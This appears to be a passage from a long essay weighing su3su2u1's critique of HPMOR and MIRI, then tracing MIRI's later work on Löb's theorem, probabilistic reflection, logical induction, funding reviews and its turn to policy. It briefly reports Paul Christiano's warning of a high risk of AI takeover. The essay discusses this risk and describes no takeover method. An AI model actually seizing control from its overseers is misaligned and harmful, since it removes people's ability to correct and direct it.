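The errors in the novel are weak evidence about MIRI's research. Yudkowsky wrote the book largely alone and for a general audience, and a mistake about wizard genetics has no bearing on a theorem in logic. Mistakes about computation or game theory are more worrying, and in the review of chapter 14 su3su2u1 asked how an AI theorist could get computability wrong. But anyone who wanted to know whether MIRI's mathematics was sound could read it, and su3su2u1's own favourable opinion of the work on Löb's theorem is better evidence than anything in the novel.

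The errors matter to someone who came to trust MIRI through HPMOR. Muehlhauser had counted the book among the institute's successes, and its notes pointed readers to jobs. A reader who took Harry's confident physics as a sign of Yudkowsky's general judgement had reason to reconsider. su3su2u1 made roughly this point when they wrote that Yudkowsky gave experts a headache by dabbling in subjects he didn't know well.

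### What readers and Yudkowsky said

Some of the novel's defenders answered that Harry is eleven and is supposed to make mistakes. su3su2u1 had anticipated this defense and argued that deliberate mistakes made the book terrible for teaching, because a reader could not tell them from the accidental ones. A critic on LessWrong added that when Harry is wrong, he is wrong about how science applies to magic, and that no other character ever tells him he has misunderstood the science itself.

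Another reader there doubted that Yudkowsky had meant the book to teach anything, since the first chapter sent people to LessWrong if they wanted to learn what Harry knew. The critic answered that far more people would read an entertaining novel than hundreds of essays. According to the novel's website, the science was standard except where otherwise specified. That claim makes it hard to excuse the physics in chapter 2 as part of Harry's character, although it doesn't make the book a textbook.

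Yudkowsky responded to some complaints while he was writing. After a reader objected to chapter 27, he added a note to chapter 29 saying that the earlier chapter's theory of empathy was not yet established. He said the same of the "timeless" physics in chapter 28, though he still expected the final theory to do without time. su3su2u1 replied that timeless formulations of quantum mechanics "don't exist". That was too strong, because the physicist Julian Barbour had proposed one, but it was fair to object that Harry treated a speculative idea as the deepest truth in physics.

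No direct reply by Yudkowsky to su3su2u1's review is known. In *HPMOR*, a long 2025 interview about the novel, Gretta asked him about his characters' flaws. He described Harry as himself at eighteen, with his wisdom and constitution scores (as in Dungeons & Dragons) swapped "and all the brakes taken off". He meant Harry to charge ahead and make mistakes while trying to do the right thing. This answers some of the complaints about Harry's arrogance, but not the ones about unitarity or genes. It also partly supports su3su2u1's nickname for Harry, "Hariezer", a blend of Harry and Eliezer.

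A LessWrong commenter who replied to the interview shared many of su3su2u1's criticisms. The commenter thought that the villain drives nearly all of the plot and that Harry keeps failing without lasting consequences or growth. But the commenter found su3su2u1's tone "sneery" and recommended a review by Alexander Wales instead, because HPMOR's fans would find it easier to read. The comment shows that a reader could dislike the tone and still find much of the criticism convincing, though it is not quite independent support because the commenter had read su3su2u1.

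The commenter thought HPMOR's rules of magic were much more consistent than those in other Harry Potter stories, including the originals. su3su2u1 thought Yudkowsky was inventing rules just so that Harry could exploit them. For example, Harry learns that a potion gives back what went into making its ingredients and at once uses acorns to release stored sunlight. Another reader defended the whole book as one of the coolest pieces of literature there is, saying that it made people want to think better and value life, which a novel can do even if the physics in chapter 2 is bad.

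### su3su2u1's credibility

su3su2u1's Tumblr no longer exists. The programmer Dan Luu hosts a copy of the review, with a note saying that he is not su3su2u1 and that hosting it does not mean he endorses it or agrees with it.

In March 2023, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum said in a post about anonymous accounts that su3su2u1 had been caught using sockpuppets, extra accounts presented as different people, in a campaign against an institution they disliked. The writer did not believe su3su2u1's denial that they had meant to create a false impression of agreement. As the writer reports it, the denial does not dispute that su3su2u1 used the accounts. The post linked to earlier material in support, but neither the original evidence nor the denial in su3su2u1's own words has been found.

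If the accusation is true, it is good reason to doubt any impression that many people independently agreed with su3su2u1. It does not affect the points about the elephant and the pulley. The accuser drew the same distinction, saying that readers can judge an abstract argument without knowing who made it, as mathematicians did when they accepted a proof from an anonymous poster on the message board 4chan. Reports of personal experience are different, because an anonymous author risks little by making them up and readers can't easily check them.

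Much of what su3su2u1 wrote about themselves rests on their word alone, including the PhD, the well-cited physics paper, nearly ten years of calculations connected with the search for the Higgs boson, and experience teaching undergraduates. The physics in the review makes some training in the subject plausible, but it can't confirm a degree or a citation count.

Most of the argument doesn't depend on those claims. Anyone can check the count of MIRI's papers against its publication list, look up what Harry says in chapter 2, or ask another physicist about unitarity. The main exception is su3su2u1's comparison of their own paper's citations with MIRI's.

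## MIRI's research after 2014

su3su2u1 doubted in 2014 that MIRI would produce work that other researchers used, while MIRI's defenders expected papers to follow from its turn to mathematics. Even su3su2u1 found one part of that mathematics interesting, the work on Löb's theorem.

### Löb's theorem and successors

Suppose T is a formal system that can handle arithmetic, and write □φ for "T proves φ" and ⊢ for "proves". Löb's theorem, in the form that *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) gives it, is

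if T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ

T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only for sentences φ that it already proves. For example, a consistent T can't prove that it will never prove 0 = 1.

The proof uses a sentence ψ that is equivalent, in T, to "if T proves ψ, then φ". If T proves ψ, it can also verify that proof, so it proves □ψ, and ψ and □ψ together give φ. T can formalise this argument, so T ⊢ (□ψ → □φ). Combined with the assumption that T ⊢ (□φ → φ), this gives T ⊢ (□ψ → φ), which is equivalent to ψ in T. So T proves ψ, therefore also □ψ, and therefore φ.

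The Löbian obstacle arises for a program, A, that acts only after proving in a formal theory T that the action is safe. A is about to hand over to a faster program, B, that follows the same rule with the same T. A can prove that any action B takes is provably safe in T. But to conclude that the action is safe, A needs □φ → φ ("if T proves φ, then φ"), where φ is "this action is safe", and it can prove this only for actions it can already prove safe. A would therefore have to check in advance everything B might do, which defeats the purpose of handing over to B.

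A could give B a weaker system that T can prove sound, but B would then have to give its own successor a still weaker one. Yudkowsky (2013) wrote in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* that the mathematical strength would tend to go down a step each time.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) extends the problem to logics of knowledge and belief. These logics usually assume that whatever an agent knows is true, which has the same form as □φ → φ and seems to produce a contradiction once the agent can reason about self-referential sentences. The paper offers two sets of axioms that avoid this. Researchers were therefore still working on the problem eleven years later, although the paper's keywords include "Agent Foundations", MIRI's own name for this kind of work, and its readers may come from much the same circle.

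### Probability instead of truth

In March 2013, MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* announced a new approach by Paul Christiano, then at Berkeley, with Yudkowsky and two Google employees, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. They started from Alfred Tarski's theorem that no language able to express arithmetic can define its own truth predicate, a formula True(⌜φ⌝) that holds exactly when φ is true. Here ⌜φ⌝ is a code number for the sentence φ. If a language could define such a formula, it would contain a sentence that is true exactly when it is not true.

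The draft replaced truth with probability. A function P gives every sentence a number from 0 to 1, and the language has a symbol for P, so its sentences can describe their own probabilities. P has to satisfy a reflection principle:

a < P(φ) < b ⇒ P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1

for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b. If φ has probability 0.7, the system is certain that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71, or within any narrower range around 0.7. The strict inequalities matter. A reader of *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* picked out a version of the formula with ≤ on the left. With that version, setting a and b both to 0.7 would make the system certain that a number is larger than 0.7 and also smaller.

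Yudkowsky's example was the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If the system gave it a probability of 0.2, reflection would make the system certain that the probability was below 0.3. It would then be certain of the sentence itself, so the probability would have to be 1. If the probability were 0.4, the same reasoning would make it 0. The only consistent probability is 0.3. The system can then be certain that the probability lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but not that it is exactly 0.3.

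The draft used a fixed-point theorem to show that such a P exists, but it gave no way to compute one. Yudkowsky said this did not yet remove the Löbian obstacle, which would take a computable version and a worked example of a program using it to modify itself. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* later showed that a P of this kind can't give any positive probability to the statement that it is coherent and obeys an internal version of the reflection principle. This is awkward for the original purpose, because a program would presumably need some such assurance about a successor that reasons the way it does.

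The paper seems to have stayed a draft on MIRI's website, but it got outside scrutiny. The mathematician John Baez wrote about it. A LessWrong reader noticed that the main theorem was trivial as stated, and a reply traced this to a missing mark in the statement; the proof established a stronger result. Yudkowsky's faith in informal review looks more justified here than it did in the 2014 argument. At least one journal article on logic cites the draft. su3su2u1 had compared citations of MIRI's peer-reviewed papers with citations of their own papers, a comparison that would have excluded this draft.

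### Logical induction

MIRI published its technical agenda in December 2014, about two months after the dispute. In it, Benya Fallenstein and Nate Soares, who later ran MIRI, set out six research topics. Most were about designing a system that reliably pursues the goals people give it, and the others were about specifying good goals and making a system accept correction when its programmers have made mistakes.

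The best-known result was "Logical Induction", which Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors finished in 2016. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, but real reasoners don't. For example, one may have to estimate the probability that a distant digit of π is 7 well before it can calculate that digit.

Garrabrant and his colleagues treated probabilities as prices. A contract pays $1 if a mathematical statement turns out to be true, and its price is the system's current probability for that statement. If the system keeps pricing "this digit is a 7" at 20 cents, a trader who sells the contract on one digit after another pays out about one time in ten, and so makes about 10 cents a contract. The system counts as a logical inductor if no trader who runs a reasonably fast program and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits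 from it, so a logical inductor's price for this contract has to move towards 10 cents.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a version of the work for a peer-reviewed conference, includes a theorem on self-knowledge that resembles the 2013 reflection principle. Roughly, if the price of a statement on day n is clearly inside some range, the system gives a probability close to 1 on that day to the claim that it is, and the shortfall shrinks to zero as n grows. The paper also tests the system on a sentence that is true only if its own price on day n is below 50 cents. At 40 cents it is true and buyers profit; at 60 it is false and sellers do. The price settles towards 50. (The rules stop traders from reacting abruptly to minute differences in price, or they could still win.)

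This time the work included an algorithm, though it was far too slow for practical use. The defenders were right that papers would come, although it took several years. Andrew Critch, who had worked at MIRI, published a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited resources in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019, and Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein published on decision theory in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2020.

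### What Open Philanthropy's reviewers thought

In 2016 Open Philanthropy had people read MIRI's work in detail, which nobody in the Tumblr argument had attempted. MIRI chose five results from the previous eighteen months for review. Each of the four that existed in writing was reviewed by two advisers from a group of four that included Christiano and Dario Amodei. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student, and Daniel Dewey, a member of its staff, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda.

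The reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". They made an exception for a 2015 conference paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on self-reference in proof-checking software, which its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. The advisers compared the whole set to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor, and thought a student with a supervisor would do substantially better.

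That estimate is equivalent to between two-thirds of a student and two students working for eighteen months. MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015. Two years earlier, su3su2u1 had made the same comparison by counting papers, and people who had read the papers now reached a similar conclusion. The two estimates aren't entirely independent, since Karnofsky, whose criticisms su3su2u1 had quoted, helped make the grant decision, but the outside reviews were new evidence.

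The estimate may have been a bit low. At Open Philanthropy's request, the selection favoured newer staff, and it left out older work that might have involved Christiano. The fifth result, logical induction, had no outside review because MIRI had not written it up yet. MIRI had also predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made real progress. This prediction was correct, but because MIRI expected the same reaction in either case, it doesn't show whether MIRI had made progress.

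The advisers also had doubts about the topic, and strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within twenty years. Today's leading systems are all based on deep learning, so this objection is stronger now than it was in 2016.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 after deciding against $1.5 million a year for two years. MIRI (2016) described the grant as its largest to date. Open Philanthropy wasn't sure of its own technical judgement, and it wanted more variety in the field. It also credited MIRI with writing in depth about how to give AI the right values as early as 2001, when few others paid attention, which supports what Alexander had said about publicity. But it believed that MIRI's way of communicating had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or afraid of being linked with it.

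The next grant was $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as the previous one. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) gave two main reasons. A machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had written a very positive review of logical induction, and Open Philanthropy had by then made more grants in the area, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement. On balance, its advisers' views still left it sceptical of the research, but it now saw a more robust case that the work had some chance of being extremely valuable.

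One expert's opinion thus brought MIRI more money than any citation count could have so soon after the paper appeared, though that expert was already interested in AI safety. Open Philanthropy gave a further $2,652,500 in 2019 and $7,703,750 in 2020, and said both times that its view of the basic pros and cons had changed little. The four grants total about $14.6 million, but anyone judging by the money alone would badly overestimate the funder's opinion of the research.

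### Research that MIRI kept to itself

In November 2018 MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay internal unless somebody specifically decided to release them. Soares, by then executive director, gave several reasons. MIRI was in a hurry, and explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time. Its researchers also said they thought more freely when they didn't have to worry about where an idea might lead.

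MIRI worried that a better understanding of AI might help people build more dangerous AI. Soares compared two kinds of mathematical advance. Interval arithmetic tracks the possible error in a calculation, which makes the answer safer to rely on but doesn't speed anything up. Probability theory, by contrast, eventually helped people invent modern machine learning. MIRI could not tell in advance which kind of insight it would have, so it preferred to wait.

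Soares also conceded most of what su3su2u1 had said about the use of MIRI's research. "ML researchers aren't running around using logical induction," he wrote, and added that they weren't supposed to. The purpose was "deconfusion", learning to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. "Logical Induction" showed how, in principle, to give sensible probabilities to mathematical statements, which nobody could do a few years earlier. This reasonably explains why a theorem can matter without users. Soares's admission also plainly answers the question su3su2u1 wanted citations to settle, and it is better evidence than a citation total, since MIRI had every reason to report users if it had them.

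His historical example is less persuasive. He likened MIRI's notes to Michael Faraday's, which were hard to follow until James Clerk Maxwell turned them into equations. But Maxwell could build on Faraday's experiments because Faraday published them.

MIRI expected more difficulty recruiting, getting useful criticism and showing donors that it deserved support. Readers commenting on Bensinger (2018), *On MIRI's new research directions*, raised some of the same problems. Ben Pace thought the policy was sensible for a group focused on research, but very bad for outreach and building a field. Donald Hobson pointed out that future recruits learn by reading MIRI's existing work, and suggested posting rough notes once they were clearly safe. TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on related problems, didn't want to spend it duplicating results that MIRI already had.

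A count of MIRI's papers after 2018 doesn't measure how much work it was doing or whether the hidden work was any good. Vance had argued in 2014 that researchers with no need to publish could work on the real problem. MIRI tried something close to that in its new research push for about three years, with more money than it had ever had, but in December 2020 Soares announced that the push had largely failed. The project was a long shot and might well have failed even if MIRI had done the work publicly, but donors learned of the failure only because MIRI chose to tell them.

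### From research to persuasion

In January 2024 MIRI said that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. It thought the field was very unlikely to learn how to make AI safe in time, and it wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards machines smarter than people. It acknowledged that nobody, including MIRI, had made much technical progress compared with what the problem required. One person at MIRI dissented in a footnote, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best and that it should concentrate on technical arguments for regulators and AI companies.

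This nearly reversed the change of 2013 and made academic citations a poor measure of most of what MIRI now did. A group that wants a treaty should be judged by whether politicians take up its proposals, and donors can check that only after a long wait.

In December 2025, MIRI sought $6 million in its first fundraiser in six years. The appeal mostly described work such as Yudkowsky and Soares's best-selling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and a governance team's draft of an international agreement. It briefly mentioned that MIRI still supported technical research on safe AI on a small scale. MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025.

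The appeal also said that MIRI's main focus from 2000 to about 2022 had been technical research. MIRI's January 2024 announcement had said that its main focus from about 2006 to 2012 was community-building. Alexander and Yudkowsky had disagreed about this in 2014, and MIRI's own accounts still differed.

A prospective donor on the Effective Altruism Forum asked for a list of recent outputs and their costs. A MIRI employee, speaking personally, called the mathematical programme of the 2010s a clear success whose ideas had become basic to later discussions of agency. He thought the push that failed had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. He said that donors who wanted to fund a specific, measurable result should give MIRI less. MIRI now more or less agreed with Karnofsky's 2012 warning that a broad mission would leave donors with little to check.

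### Later critics and Christiano

Some critics reached conclusions similar to su3su2u1's through different reasoning. In *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life*, a 2015 post, the departing organiser of a reading group complained that the community drew firm conclusions from thought experiments. The organiser wanted experiments on how AI systems represent their goals, and recommended that donors give to the Future of Life Institute instead of MIRI. A commenter replied that experiments are excellent where people can run them, but AI safety might be more like cryptography, where theory often has to come first. Neither the post nor Open Philanthropy's long 2016 assessment mentions su3su2u1.

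su3su2u1 had quoted Christiano as someone who doubted that AI would take off suddenly, yet Christiano was the most optimistic of Open Philanthropy's advisers about MIRI's work. In November 2026 he told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he thought there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'*. He could still doubt a sudden takeoff, since AI could take over after fast but continuous improvement. His warning also doesn't show that MIRI's research was good, because MIRI could be right about the danger and still have spent years on theorems that do little to reduce it.

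The question of how MIRI's circle treats outside researchers came up again in 2025–26, when Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an academic AI safety researcher, argued with Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. Hadfield-Menell had helped develop cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a mathematical model in which a person and a robot share a goal that only the person knows. He meant it as a precise language for describing safety problems, but said people on LessWrong had attacked it as a failed solution to the whole problem. He said most trained researchers who tried to engage there would have a similar experience.

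Habryka answered that LessWrong had more than a hundred posts and at least five hundred comments on the idea, and that Hadfield-Menell's co-author, Stuart Russell, had promoted it as much more than a language. He also pointed out that Hadfield-Menell had never explained himself on the site. These are fair points, but the number of posts doesn't refute the complaint, because a hundred posts or citations can all repeat one misunderstanding.

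Lawrence Chan, who had worked alongside Hadfield-Menell at Berkeley, thought both men were partly right. He blamed MIRI in part for reading the work uncharitably, but said the Berkeley group hadn't tried very hard to communicate either. Hadfield-Menell had explained the idea to him several times, beginning around 2017, and Chan was sorry that he had never written it up.
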